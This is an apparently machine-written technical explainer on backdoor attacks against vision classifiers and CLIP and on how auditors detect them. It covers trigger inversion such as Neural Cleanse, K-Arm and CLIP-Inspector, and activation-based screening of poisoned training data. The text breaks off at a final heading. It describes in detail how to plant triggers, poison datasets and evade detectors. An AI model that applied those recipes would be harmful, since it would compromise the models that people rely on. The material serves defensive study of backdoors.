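# Locating backdoor triggers in vision models by intervening on their internal activations

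## Backdoors in image models and how their detection is judged

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "stop sign" or "speed limit". A backdoor, also called a trojan, is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in the model and that appears only when the picture contains a trigger, which is a pattern or change the attacker chose. The model then returns the attacker's label, called the target class. On other pictures it is about as accurate as a model without a backdoor, so the usual check, accuracy on held-back test images, doesn't reveal the backdoor. Auditors try to identify backdoored models and, when they can, find the trigger.

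To plant a backdoor, an attacker needs a way to influence training. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) described two opportunities, which arise when a user pays an outside firm to train a model or downloads a finished model and adapts it. Both practices remain common, and the growth of training sets has added a third opportunity. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) explain it in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of the US government research programme TrojAI. Large image collections are often spread across many web domains, and when a domain's registration lapses, anyone can buy it and serve altered images to everyone who later downloads the collection. They also list insiders as a threat, but acknowledge that few of these attacks have yet happened on a broad scale.

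### One poisoned image

The simplest experiment in *BadNets* used MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits. To make a model read 7s as 1s, for example, the attacker copies some pictures of 7s, turns on one bright pixel in the bottom right corner of each copy, where the original pictures are always dark, and labels the copies 1. The attacker then adds the copies to the training set. Training runs as usual, adjusting the model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers, until the predictions fit the labels as closely as possible. The bright pixel always predicts the label 1, while the strokes of a 7 do not, because thousands of unaltered 7s are labelled 7. A model fits the poisoned data best if the pixel overrides the strokes, and training tends to produce such a model.

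Gu and colleagues tried all 90 pairs of source and target digits. Error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than for a model without a backdoor, and the backdoored models failed to output the attacker's label on at most 0.09% of triggered images. In a second experiment, they added a yellow square the size of a Post-it note to images of stop signs. The model classified about 90% of these as speed-limit signs. It made the same mistake, with 95% confidence, on a photograph of a stop sign near the researchers' office with a Post-it stuck to it.

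Some triggers work on images of any class, and others only on images of particular classes. Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020) call these class-agnostic and class-specific triggers in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*. An auditor who tests a class-specific trigger only on images from other classes will see nothing unusual.

### The forms a trigger takes

The bright pixel and the yellow square are patches: they replace a small region and leave the rest of the picture alone. A blended trigger covers the whole picture faintly. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, mixed a pattern $v$ into an image $x$ as

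$$\tilde{x} = \lambda v + (1-\lambda)x,$$

so that with $\lambda = 0.2$ a fifth of each pixel's value comes from the pattern. Their attacker knew neither the model nor its training data. About 50 poisoned pictures in a face-recognition set of some 600,000 were enough for more than 90% of triggered pictures to receive the target label. They also made a physical trigger out of a pair of reading glasses.

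Later attacks dropped the added pattern. In *WaNet*, Nguyen and Tran (2021) warp the picture slightly instead. They lay a coarse grid of points over it, usually four by four, give each point a small random displacement, and interpolate smoothly between the points so that every pixel shifts a little. They use the same displacement field for every picture. Their first models learned pixel-level side effects of the warping instead of the warp itself, which made the backdoor easier to detect. They therefore added training pictures warped by randomly disturbed versions of the field, with the correct labels kept, which forced the models to learn the exact warp. The attack then worked on roughly 99% or more of pictures across four datasets. People asked to tell warped pictures from originals misjudged 28% of them, compared with less than 8% for patches, blends and two other older kinds of trigger.

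Colour quantisation is harder still to see. Wang, Zhai and Ma (2022), in *BppAttack*, an attack usually shortened to BPP, cut the number of shades available to each colour channel. Write $M$ for the highest pixel value in the original (255 with eight bits per channel) and $D$ for the highest value that fits into the reduced number of bits (31 with five). A pixel value $x$ then becomes

$$T(x) = \frac{M}{D}\,\mathrm{round}\left(\frac{D\,x}{M}\right).$$

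At its default setting of five bits, the attack reduces 256 shades to 32, so a value of 100 becomes about 99. It then applies dithering, which spreads the rounding errors over neighbouring pixels to prevent visible bands. The attack success rate was above 99.7% on all four datasets. People asked to tell triggered pictures from clean ones were wrong 49.4% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

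The attacks above add the trigger in the same way to every picture, but two others tailor the added pattern to each picture. *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020), known as SSBA, uses a neural network to hide a short string of text in a picture as faint noise, which differs from picture to picture. *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (Nguyen and Tran, 2020) trains a generator to draw a separate pattern for each picture, with a penalty when two patterns look too much alike. During training, a picture that carries another picture's pattern keeps its correct label. As a result, the model still classified 88% to 97% of such pictures correctly. Trigger inversion, which reconstructs a trigger by optimisation, usually searches for one small pattern that works on every picture, and for these attacks there may be none.

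Clean-label poisoning avoids suspicious labels instead of disguising the trigger. In the attacks above, somebody who inspects the training set might notice a 7 marked as a 1. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) tested how easily such pictures can be found. They trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted pictures and used it to rank 50,000 training pictures, 100 of them poisoned, by how badly their labels fitted. The 300 worst fits included about 20 of the poisoned pictures. An attacker can avoid wrong labels by stamping the trigger only on pictures that already belong to the target class, but the model can then learn the label from the content without using the trigger. Even with a quarter of the pictures poisoned this way, the attack passed 50% success for only one class. Turner and colleagues solved this by distorting the pictures before stamping them, just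 enough to make them hard to classify while a person would still agree with the label, so that the model relies on the trigger.

*Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) notes that clean-label attacks need more poisoned images and succeed less often. Researchers still study them, though. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) divides the literature into clean-label attacks and "dirty-label" attacks, which change labels.

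### Triggers that nobody planted

Clean models have weaknesses that look much like backdoors. A model that has only seen cows on grass may treat grass as evidence of a cow, and Reese and colleagues call such learned shortcuts "natural" trojans. A natural trigger is a feature that pushes many images into one class even though no attacker planted it. Such a feature can also be computed from a trained model by optimising a pattern to fool the model on almost any picture. Gao and colleagues describe this pattern, called a universal adversarial patch, as a "ghost" backdoor because it exists even in a clean model. They note that the patch depends on the model, whereas an attacker planting a backdoor can choose any trigger, and that a planted trigger usually succeeds far more often.

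The second difference is one of degree, which makes auditing harder. If a search finds a pattern that moves 70% of pictures into one class, the model certainly has a weakness, but that doesn't show that anyone planted it. Reese and colleagues report that false alarms of this sort, from ordinary errors and from adversarial patterns, were a problem throughout their programme.

### What an auditor asks, and with what in hand

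Backdoor detection involves four separate questions: whether the model is backdoored, which class is the target, what the trigger is, and which internal parts of the model carry the backdoor. Answering one does not necessarily answer the others. A statistical test on the weights may flag a model without identifying the target class. A reconstructed pattern may set off the backdoor but look nothing like the attacker's trigger. An auditor may find the responsible neurons without knowing what image would activate them.

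What an auditor can investigate depends on what they can access. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) distinguishes an attacker who controls all of training from one who can only add images to the training data. In the first case, the defender has only the finished model and the images it later receives, while in the second they can also inspect the training set. The paper also separates white-box access, where the defender can read weights and activations, from black-box access, where they can see only inputs and outputs.

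| The auditor holds | What this allows | Questions within reach |
|---|---|---|
| The training data | Searching for mislabelled or otherwise odd pictures | Backdoored or not; target class; trigger, since the poisoned pictures contain it |
| The weights and some clean pictures | Searching for a pattern that sends the pictures to one class; changing the model's insides and watching the output | All four, though the pattern found may only be a stand-in for the real trigger |
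| The weights alone | Searching for statistical oddities in the weights | Backdoored or not; sometimes the target class or the parts involved |
| A suspicious picture and the model | Covering or altering regions and watching the label | Target class; position of the trigger; internal parts, if the weights are readable |

The suspicious image is the strongest of these clues, but an auditor who examines a model before anyone uses it rarely has one. Most work on auditing finished models therefore assumes that the auditor has the model's weights and a modest number of clean images.

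### Layers, activations and the residual stream

A neural network computes its answer in layers. Each layer takes the numbers produced by the previous one and applies

$$a_l = \phi(W_l a_{l-1} + b_l),$$

where $a_{l-1}$ holds the incoming numbers, $W_l$ and $b_l$ are weights and offsets fixed by training, and $\phi$ is a simple non-linear function. The entries of $a_l$ are activations: each is the output of one neuron for the picture at hand. Weights stay the same from picture to picture, while activations change. The last layer yields one raw score per class, the logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

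In a convolutional network, the older standard design for vision, each neuron takes input from a small region, and all neurons in a channel apply the same filter at different positions. A channel therefore maps where a feature occurs in the image.

Unlike a convolutional network, a vision transformer cuts the picture into square patches and turns each one into a vector called a token. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, for example, gives 196 patches that are 16 pixels wide. (These patches are unrelated to patch triggers.) An extra token, the [CLS] token, starts with no picture content and gathers information from the others, and the model makes its prediction from it at the end. Each token's vector passes through a stack of blocks, and each block adds its result to the vector instead of replacing it. The running total is called the residual stream. Attention layers move information between tokens,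 and the layers between them process each token separately. This difference in design matters in practice because, as Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) point out in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, defences that do well on convolutional networks do much worse on transformers.

### Observation and intervention

Gu and colleagues averaged the activations in the last convolutional layer of their road-sign model separately over clean and triggered pictures. Three groups of neurons were active only when the trigger was present. This observation does not establish whether these neurons push the output towards the wrong label or only respond to the yellow square used as the trigger, while another mechanism produces the wrong label.

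Telling the two apart requires changing the neurons and checking whether the output changes. The researchers did something close to this when they retrained a model from American to Swedish signs. Before retraining, they multiplied the weights leading into the suspect neurons by 20. Accuracy then fell from 61.6% to 45.1% on triggered pictures and from 74.9% to 68.3% on clean ones. The larger drop on triggered pictures is decent evidence that the neurons matter to the backdoor, but the test does not isolate their effect, because clean accuracy also fell and the researchers retrained each version of the model separately before measuring it.

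An activation-level intervention changes a model's internal activations while it processes a picture, leaving its weights fixed. Ablation removes an activation, for example by setting it to zero or to its average. Activation patching replaces an activation from one picture with the corresponding activation from another. A third intervention adds or subtracts a trigger direction, a vector in activation space along which triggered pictures differ from clean ones. Karayalçin and colleagues do both in vision transformers. If adding the vector to a clean picture's activations produces the target class, the vector is enough to set off the backdoor. If subtracting it from a triggered picture's activations restores the correct label, the backdoor depended on it.

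A successful intervention must restore the correct label on images that contain the trigger. A model with half its neurons set to zero will also stop predicting the target class, because it can no longer recognise anything. A fall in attack success is therefore weak evidence that an intervention worked unless accuracy on clean images stays high.

### Scoring an audit

Suppose a classifier has ten classes and an auditor has 100 clean test pictures, ten from each. The model labels 94 correctly, so its clean accuracy is 94%. The auditor then adds the trigger to the 90 pictures outside the target class, and the model gives 81 of them the target label. The attack success rate (ASR) is 81 out of 90, or 90%. Turner and colleagues exclude pictures that already belong to the target class because those would count as successes even if the trigger did nothing. With two equally common classes, including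 them would give a useless trigger an ASR of around 50%.

These two numbers describe the attack, whereas judging a detector requires a collection of backdoored and clean models. Suppose a detector gives three backdoored models suspicion scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three clean models 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. With a threshold of 0.5, it catches two of the three backdoored models (a true positive rate of 67%) and clears two of the three clean ones (a true negative rate of 67%). Raising the threshold to 0.65 clears all three clean models and still catches the same two backdoored ones. AUROC, which doesn't depend on a particular threshold, is the probability that a random backdoored model scores higher than a random clean one. The backdoored model scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs here, so the AUROC is 0.89, where 0.5 would be chance. Even with a high AUROC, the auditor still has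 to choose a threshold for new models whose status is unknown.

Localisation is measured by intersection over union (IoU), which is the overlap between the predicted and true trigger areas divided by the total area they cover. If the trigger is a 3 by 3 pixel square and a method marks a 4 by 4 square that contains it, the overlap is 9 pixels, the total area is 16, and the IoU is 0.56. Marking an entire 32 by 32 picture would score below 0.01. But a warp or colour quantisation changes the entire picture, so marking all of it scores 1 without identifying the change. A better test for such triggers is to apply the recovered change to new pictures and count how many the model assigns to the target class.

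## Reconstructing the trigger by searching over input images

Trigger inversion needs only a model's weights and some clean images. It starts by adding an arbitrary pattern to the images and measuring how far the model is from assigning them all to one chosen class. The gradient of that measure gives the effect of a small change in each pixel, and the search uses it to improve the pattern. The search repeats these steps until the pattern makes the model assign the images to the chosen class. Since the auditor doesn't know which class the backdoor targets, most methods run the search once for each class.

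Some patterns also make clean models misclassify images, so most methods that search for a trigger rely on the pattern's size. A planted trigger is usually much smaller than any pattern that would have the same effect on a model without a backdoor.

### Neural Cleanse

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method that later researchers mostly extend or use as a baseline. Suppose a model labels any image containing a yellow square as a speed-limit sign. The smallest change that makes the model give every image that label is then no larger than the square. Making it label every image as some other sign, for which it has no backdoor, should take a much larger change.

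The method describes a trigger with two arrays of numbers. The pattern $\Delta$ holds a colour for every pixel, and the mask $m$ sets how strongly that colour replaces the original one. For the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$, and colour channel $c$, the altered image is

$$x'_{i,j,c} = (1-m_{i,j})\,x_{i,j,c} + m_{i,j}\,\Delta_{i,j,c}.$$

Where $m_{i,j}=0$ the pixel keeps its colour, and where $m_{i,j}=1$ the pattern replaces it completely. Real patch triggers use only these two values, but the search also allows everything in between, so that it can adjust the mask in small steps. For a candidate target class $y_t$ and a set $X$ of clean images, it then solves

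$$\min_{m,\Delta}\ \ell\big(y_t, f(x')\big) + \lambda\,|m| \quad \text{for } x \in X.$$

Here $f$ is the model, and $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss, which is near zero when the model gives $y_t$ a probability near 1 for the altered image. The mask size $|m|$ is the sum of the mask's values, so a solid 4 by 4 patch has size 16. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much mask size matters relative to the loss. Wang and colleagues adjust it during the search so that the model still classifies more than 99% of the altered images as $y_t$. The result is roughly the smallest mask that works for that class.

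### The outlier test

After running the search for every class, the auditor has one mask size per class and looks for one that is abnormally small. The test uses the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the sizes from their own median. The anomaly index of a class with mask size $s$ is

$$\frac{|s-\text{median}|}{1.4826\times \text{MAD}}.$$

The constant 1.4826 makes the denominator equal the standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal distribution. Wang and colleagues flag a class if its index exceeds 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

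For example, a model with ten classes might have mask sizes of 92, 88, 101, 95, 12, 97, 85, 104, 90 and 99. The median is 93.5. The distances from it are 1.5, 5.5, 7.5, 1.5, 81.5, 3.5, 8.5, 10.5, 3.5 and 5.5, and their median is 5.5. The class with size 12 scores 81.5 / (1.4826 × 5.5), or about 10, while no other class scores above 1.3. With the ordinary mean and standard deviation, the same class would be only about 2.9 standard deviations from the mean, because the outlier lowers the mean and inflates the standard deviation.

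The threshold of 2 flags clean models more often than it seems to, because an auditor tests every class. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) gives a model with an index above 2 a more than 95% chance of being backdoored, but 95% is the probability that a single normally distributed value lies within that distance of the median. If the mask sizes of a clean ten-class model were normally distributed, there would be about a one-in-five chance that at least one mask was small enough to be flagged. With 1,283 classes, about 29 would be flagged by chance.

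Wang and colleagues had a model of that size, which recognised the faces of 1,283 people, and the test wrongly flagged 23 classes in addition to the real target. Their other results were better. Across six backdoored models, covering handwritten digits, traffic signs and faces, the highest index was always above 3, while in the clean counterparts it was always below 2. These were fairly easy cases, though, because each model had one target class and four of the six triggers were white squares that covered about 1% of the image.

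### Choosing which class to search next

Running a full search for every class is slow. For the model with 1,283 classes, each search took 14.6 seconds on average and the whole scan took 5.2 hours. Scanning some larger face models took up to 17 days. Wang and colleagues shortened the scan by stopping every search early and continuing only with the 100 classes that had the smallest masks, plus 100 chosen at random to estimate the normal range. This reduced the 5.2-hour scan to 1.3 hours.

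The shortcut fails when the real target class's mask shrinks slowly at first. In *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021) sampled backdoored models and found that the target class had the smallest mask after two rounds of searching in only 60% to 70% of them. Class-specific triggers make the problem worse because the auditor has to search every pair of source and target classes. For a model with 23 classes, that means 506 searches, compared with 23 for triggers that work on all classes.

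Their method, K-Arm, borrows from the problem of a gambler deciding which of several slot machines ("arms") to play next. Each class or pair of classes is an arm. K-Arm runs two rounds on every arm, then picks one arm per round. In about 70% of these rounds, it picks the arm with the best score. The score is the sum of how fast the arm's mask has been shrinking and a term that grows as the mask gets smaller. In the other 30%, it picks at random, so arms that start poorly get more chances. By the end of the search, the true target had the smallest mask in around 90% of the sampled models. Reese and colleagues report that K-Arm cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with Neural Cleanse and ABS, an older method that stimulates neurons to find candidates.

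One of the two additions that account for much of K-Arm's performance is a screening step before the search, which discards classes whose logits are rarely high on clean images. Training on many triggered images makes a model associate the target class with features of all the other classes, so the target's logit tends to be high even without the trigger. On ImageNet, screening left 20 of the 1,000 classes to search, and a scan took under four minutes, compared with more than 55 hours for Neural Cleanse.

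The other addition deals with natural triggers. If two traffic signs look alike, a small pattern can make a model mistake the first for the second, and an equally small one can usually do the reverse. A planted trigger tends to work in only one direction. K-Arm therefore searches in both directions and prioritises pairs whose masks differ greatly in size. On three sets of models from the TrojAI programme, this two-way search raised accuracy from 75–80% to 89–91%. Ex-Ray, a related check, compares internal features instead of mask sizes.

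K-Arm replaces the outlier test with a fixed limit on mask size. It classifies a model as backdoored if the smallest mask is below 300, or below 350 for ImageNet models. To find a suitable limit for a new kind of model, an auditor would first need some models already known to be clean or backdoored.

### Better guesses about what a trigger looks like

A faster search can still find the wrong pattern. Neural networks are so complex that the search almost always finds some pattern for every class, backdoor or not. In *Towards Inspecting and Eliminating Trojan Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, a later version of *TABOR* (2019), Guo, Wang and colleagues compared the false patterns with the correct ones. Most false patterns were too large and didn't overlap the planted trigger at all. Even the correct ones often extended well beyond the trigger.

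TABOR adds penalties to the loss for overly large patterns, prunes the result with techniques for explaining a model's decisions, and then applies a new outlier test. The TABOR paper reports that, on 112 models, the method detected backdoors and reconstructed triggers much better than Neural Cleanse. Shen and colleagues got less favourable results in independent tests. On a set of small TrojAI models, TABOR classified 80% correctly and Neural Cleanse 72%. On three harder sets, TABOR's accuracy was only 55% to 60%, and it took more than eight hours per model. They attribute the low accuracy to natural triggers, which produced a huge number of false alarms.

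According to *CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026), PixelBackdoor (2022) represents a trigger with two learned sets of values, one that brightens pixels and one that darkens them, instead of a separate mask and pattern. It measures the trigger's size by the number of pixels that change. Neural Cleanse adds up mask values instead, so a faint mask over many pixels can count as much as a solid patch.

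Reconstructed masks often consist of specks scattered across the image, unlike any sticker an attacker would use. Hu, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Trigger Hunting with a Topological Prior for Trojan Detection*, penalise this scatter in a method called TopoTrigger. They treat the mask as a landscape, where higher values are higher ground, and imagine it under water. As the water level falls, each peak $p$ first appears as an island, at a height called its birth, and later joins a higher island, at a height called its death. The penalty is

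$$L_{\text{topo}} = \sum_{p \neq p^*} \big(\text{birth}(p)-\text{death}(p)\big)^2,$$

where $p^*$ is the most prominent peak, which the penalty leaves alone. If a second peak has height 0.6 and joins the main island at 0.2, it adds $0.4^2 = 0.16$. The search can lower this cost by flattening the second peak or by filling the gap between the two. Either way it moves towards a single connected patch, whose shape and size remain free.

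TopoTrigger also avoids searching class by class. It pushes images out of their correct class without specifying a target class. This saves time when there are many classes, but the images may end up in a neighbouring class instead of the attacker's target. Hu and colleagues therefore run the search several times and add a reward for patterns that differ from earlier ones in colour or position, which raises the chance that one of them is the real trigger.

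The search produces many candidate triggers, most of them false, so a second neural network uses the candidates' shape, colour and effect on activations to classify the model as clean or backdoored. Training this network requires models already known to be clean or backdoored. Reese and colleagues report that accuracy rises by about 10% for each tenfold increase in the number of these models.

### Object detectors

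An object detector draws a labeled box around each object it finds in an image. Most of its candidate boxes never appear in the output. A trigger search therefore has to cover the possible source classes, target classes, pattern positions and affected boxes. Reese and colleagues report that Neural Cleanse, ABS and similar scanners took an average of 50 hours to scan one detector.

ODSCAN reduces the number of combinations step by step. It first uses clean images to select a few likely pairs of classes. For each pair, it places a pattern near an object and briefly optimises the pattern to change all the boxes at once. It then continues with only the boxes where the model's confidence in the target class is unusually high. The search also restricts the pattern to a polygon, since a trigger for a physical object is most likely a patch.

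Success rates alone don't separate real triggers from natural ones in object detectors. Attackers can train a detector to respond only to the exact trigger, and an imperfect reconstruction may then work on only 50% to 70% of images. Patches for clean detectors can also work on more than 50%. ODSCAN therefore also uses the model's confidence in individual boxes. It classified 94% of 594 models correctly, compared with 61% for methods adapted from image classifiers, and took a few hundred seconds per model.

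### CLIP-Inspector

All these methods except PixelBackdoor assume the trigger is something like a patch. Jindal and colleagues dropped that assumption for CLIP, a model that turns images and text into vectors in a shared space. CLIP classifies an image by comparing its vector with those of captions such as "a photo of a dog". A company can adapt CLIP to its own classes through prompt tuning, which leaves the large image and text networks unchanged. The version they study trains only a small extra network, which adjusts the captions based on the image's vector.

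A firm hired to do the tuning can plant a backdoor in the small network. The BadCLIP attack adds faint noise over the whole image. The noise barely changes the image's vector, but it makes the small network shift the captions so that the target class matches best. A search that penalises mask size does badly against this attack because it tends to push a few pixels to extreme values, whereas the real trigger changes every pixel slightly.

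CLIP-Inspector therefore limits how much each pixel may change, not how many pixels change. For each candidate class $c$ it looks for a single perturbation $\delta$, added to every image, that minimises

$$L(\delta) = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\Big[l_c(x+\delta)-\max_{c'\neq c} l_{c'}(x+\delta)\Big], \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \frac{4}{255}.$$

The score $l_c$ is the similarity between the image and the caption for class $c$. The bracket is the margin by which $c$ beats its strongest competitor. If the target scores 0.24 and the other classes score 0.27 and 0.20, the margin is −0.03, and the search tries to raise the 0.24 and lower the 0.27. It ignores the 0.20 because that isn't the highest competing score. The bound keeps every colour value within 4 steps of its original value on the 0–255 scale, a change too small for most people to notice.

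The images in $D$ are unrelated to the model's task. Jindal and colleagues took 1,000 unlabelled pictures from Open Images, a public collection, and excluded any that showed a candidate class. Unrelated images work because the backdoor sends almost any triggered image to the target class. An outside auditor can therefore check the model without seeing the client's data. Using fewer images lowered the reconstructed patterns' ASR, by 5 to 10% with 500 images and by 50 to 60% with 100.

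One pass over the images, about 32 steps, is enough for each class. CLIP-Inspector then measures the pattern's ASR on other unrelated images. A backdoored class should have a high ASR and a low loss, so the anomaly score is

$$S(c) = z_{\text{ASR}}(c) - z_{\text{loss}}(c),$$

where each $z$ is the number of standard deviations by which the class differs from the average class in the same model. The method standardises these scores once more and flags the model if the highest is at least 2.

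To test CLIP-Inspector, Jindal and colleagues trained a clean model and four backdoored ones for each of ten image datasets. The backdoors used BadCLIP, blended triggers, WaNet's warping and a sparse, nearly invisible trigger called SIBA. CLIP-Inspector correctly classified 47 of the 50 models as clean or backdoored.

| | CLIP-Inspector | PixelBackdoor | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.973 | 0.687 | 0.495 |
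| Target classes found, out of 40 | 37 | 24 | 4 |
| Other classes flagged by mistake | 3 | 55 | 140 |
| Time to scan 50 classes | Under 1 hour | 8 hours | 6 hours |

The choice of loss explains part of the gap to Neural Cleanse. In tests on BadCLIP, patterns found with the margin loss had an ASR of 91% for the backdoored class, compared with 81% for cross-entropy and 78% for raising only the target's score. But most of the gap probably comes from the kind of trigger, because Neural Cleanse was designed to find small patches and most of these triggers cover the whole image. The bound of 4/255 is also the one BadCLIP uses, and a real auditor wouldn't know the attacker's limit.

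The test also made detection easier by scanning at most 50 candidate classes per model and always including the real target among them. At the reported speed, checking all 1,000 ImageNet classes could take up to 20 hours. The false-alarm rate is uncertain because the test included only ten clean models, one of which the method wrongly flagged. The three errors came from datasets with classes that the models struggled to tell apart, such as aircraft types and textures.

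Jindal and colleagues also tried an attack designed to defeat CLIP-Inspector, in which the model learns to ignore near-copies of the trigger. The attack lowered the success of the reconstructed patterns by about 20%, but CLIP-Inspector still detected the backdoors reliably. It also lowered the trigger's own attack success rate from 98% to 64%. They did not test triggers that are meaningful objects or features instead of added patterns.

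### Where the search fails

The outlier test misses large triggers because their masks are no smaller than those of clean classes. On 32 by 32 traffic-sign images, Wang and colleagues could not detect white squares larger than about 14 by 14 pixels. The limit varies by task: they detected triggers covering up to 39% of the image in the face-recognition model, which has 1,283 classes, but only up to 18% for handwritten digits, where there are ten classes and a clean class needs a smaller mask.

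Image-dependent triggers cause a more basic problem, because there may be no single pattern to find. When Shen and colleagues tested K-Arm on the input-aware attack, the mask reconstructed for the target class was not unusually small. Their check on clean-image logits still identified the target class in every backdoored model, with no false alarms. But because it uses only the logits, it tells the auditor nothing about the trigger itself. FeatureRE and UNICORN also constrain the search with the model's internal features, to find triggers that are not small patches.

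An attacker can also plant several backdoors. The outlier test assumes that most classes are clean, and it became unreliable when more than 8 of the 43 traffic-sign classes were targets. The searches still recovered the right triggers, so a person inspecting the reconstructed patterns could have spotted them. With nine triggers for a single class, each run found only one. Wang and colleagues had to alternate between finding a trigger and retraining the model to ignore it, and after three rounds all nine had an ASR below 5%. Attackers can also train a model to resist gradient search in general.

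Even a successful search may return something other than the attacker's trigger. *Pick your Poison* (2023) gives an example from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Neural Cleanse reconstructed a pattern that looked like an aeroplane and made the model classify nearly all images as "airplane", although nobody had poisoned that class. The search had found features that the model legitimately uses to recognise aeroplanes.

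How closely the reconstructed trigger matches the original depends on how the attacker planted the backdoor. When Wang and colleagues poisoned the training data with white squares, the reconstructed patterns appeared in the right place and looked roughly similar, though one had a mask size of 171, compared with 576 for the original. They also examined two face models whose attackers had designed the trigger to activate particular neurons strongly. The patterns reconstructed from these models appeared in a different part of the image, and one had a mask size of 311, compared with 3,481 for the real trigger. Both patterns still set off the backdoor almost every time.

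Such a stand-in can be good enough for repair. Wang and colleagues retrained all six of their models on images that carried the reconstructed pattern and the correct label, and the real trigger's ASR fell below 7% in each. The stand-in is a poorer guide to the model's internal parts. In one of the two face models, they switched off the 30% of neurons in the second-to-last layer that responded most to the reconstructed pattern. This cut that pattern's ASR to 10%, but the real trigger still worked on 87% of images.

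## Spotting poisoned training images by their activations

An auditor who has the training set can look for the attacker's actual trigger instead of a stand-in, because the poisoned images contain it. Finding a few hundred such images among tens of thousands is difficult. The methods in this section run every training image through a model trained on the suspect data, compare the activations of images that share a label, and return a list of suspicious images. They do not change the activations.

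### Activation clustering

A backdoored traffic-sign model labels a real speed-limit sign "speed limit" because of the sign's usual features, but it gives a mislabelled stop sign the same label because of the stop-sign features together with the yellow square. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) reasoned in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* that this difference should be visible in the activations.

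Activation clustering handles one label at a time. It records each image's activations in the last hidden layer and compresses them to ten numbers using independent component analysis, which looks for directions along which the activations vary independently. Without this compression, each image would have so many coordinates that distance would be a poor measure of similarity. The k-means algorithm then splits the images into two clusters, placing each image in the cluster whose average is nearest.

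Since k-means returns two clusters even for a clean class, the auditor has to decide whether the split means anything. One clue is relative size. When 15% of a class was poisoned, the clusters held about 15% and 85% of the images, while clean classes split more evenly, at worst 30% to 70%. Another is the silhouette score. If an image's average distance is $a$ to the rest of its own cluster and $b$ to the other cluster, its score is

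$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)},$$

and the class's score is the average over its images. A score near 1 means two well-separated clusters, and a score near 0 means that they overlap. Clean classes scored at most 0.11 and most poisoned ones at least 0.15, so Chen and colleagues suggest a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15.

Both clues can fail on the same class. A class of warning signs with 30% poison split 29% to 71% and scored 0.09, while the clean class of handwritten 4s split 30% to 70% and had the same score. A slower test worked better. It trains a new model without the suspicious cluster, then uses that model to classify the cluster. The new model gives most clean images their own label, but it assigns poisoned ones to the class they came from. Chen and colleagues divided the number of images that got their own label by the number in the most common other class. The ratio was at most 0.13 for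 poisoned clusters and at least 3.5 for clean ones.

On MNIST, with 10% of the data poisoned, clustering the activations separated poisoned from clean images with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. These conditions were favourable, though, since the poisoned images had wrong labels and a fixed, visible trigger, and made up a large share of each class.

### Spectral signatures

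Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, gave each image a score instead of assigning it to a cluster. For each label, they take the activations $a_i$ from a late layer and centre them by subtracting their average $\bar a$. They then find the top singular vector $v$, which is the direction of length 1 along which the centred activations vary most. An image's score is its squared projection onto that direction:

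$$s_i = \big((a_i-\bar a)\cdot v\big)^2.$$

The method removes the images with the highest scores and trains a new model on the rest. It removes 1.5 times as many images as the auditor thinks may be poisoned.

To see why $v$ should point towards the poison, let $e$ be the poisoned share of the class and $D$ the difference between the average activations of poisoned and clean images. The poison moves the class average by $eD$. Relative to the new average, clean images are centred at $-eD$ and poisoned ones at $(1-e)D$. If both groups have the same covariance $\Sigma$ around their own centres, the covariance of the whole class is

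$$\Sigma + (1-e)\,e^2\,DD^\top + e\,(1-e)^2\,DD^\top = \Sigma + e(1-e)\,DD^\top.$$

The extra term adds variance only along $D$. If $D$ is long enough, its direction has the most variance, and $v$ lines up with it. An auditor with clean and triggered versions of the same images could calculate this direction by subtracting their activations, but here it has to be estimated from a class whose clean and poisoned images haven't been separated.

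Suppose clean activations have variance 1 in every direction and 5% of the images are poisoned, so that $e(1-e) = 0.0475$. A shift of length 6 adds 0.0475 × 36 = 1.71 to the top variance, raising it to about 2.71. Along $D$, the poisoned images are centred 5.7 from the average, and the clean ones 0.3 on the other side. If both groups are normally distributed, removing the images with the top 7.5% of scores catches nearly all the poisoned images. A shift of length 2 raises the top variance only to 1.19, and the same cut catches just under half of the poisoned images, even if $v$ still points exactly along $D$.

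Tran and colleagues proved that the top direction separates the two groups, with errors below a share $e$ of each, whenever

$$\|D\|^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{e},$$

where neither group's variance exceeds $\sigma^2$ in any direction. In the example, this requires a shift of about 11, so the condition is stricter than necessary. It also shows that rarer poison is harder to find, since halving $e$ raises the required length by 41%.

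The experiments used CIFAR-10, adding 250 or 500 poisoned images to a class of 5,000. When triggered aeroplanes were added to the class "bird", the largest variance rose from 1,194 to 1,613, while the second-largest rose only from 1,116 to 1,207. One round of removal usually left ten or fewer poisoned images. In the worst case it left 57 of 250, but the attack success rate after retraining still fell from 74% to 2%, close to the 1.2% for a model trained on clean data. The method didn't work on raw pixels. Training amplifies the trigger's signal because the trigger predicts the label well, which makes the poisoned images easier to find.

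### SPECTRE

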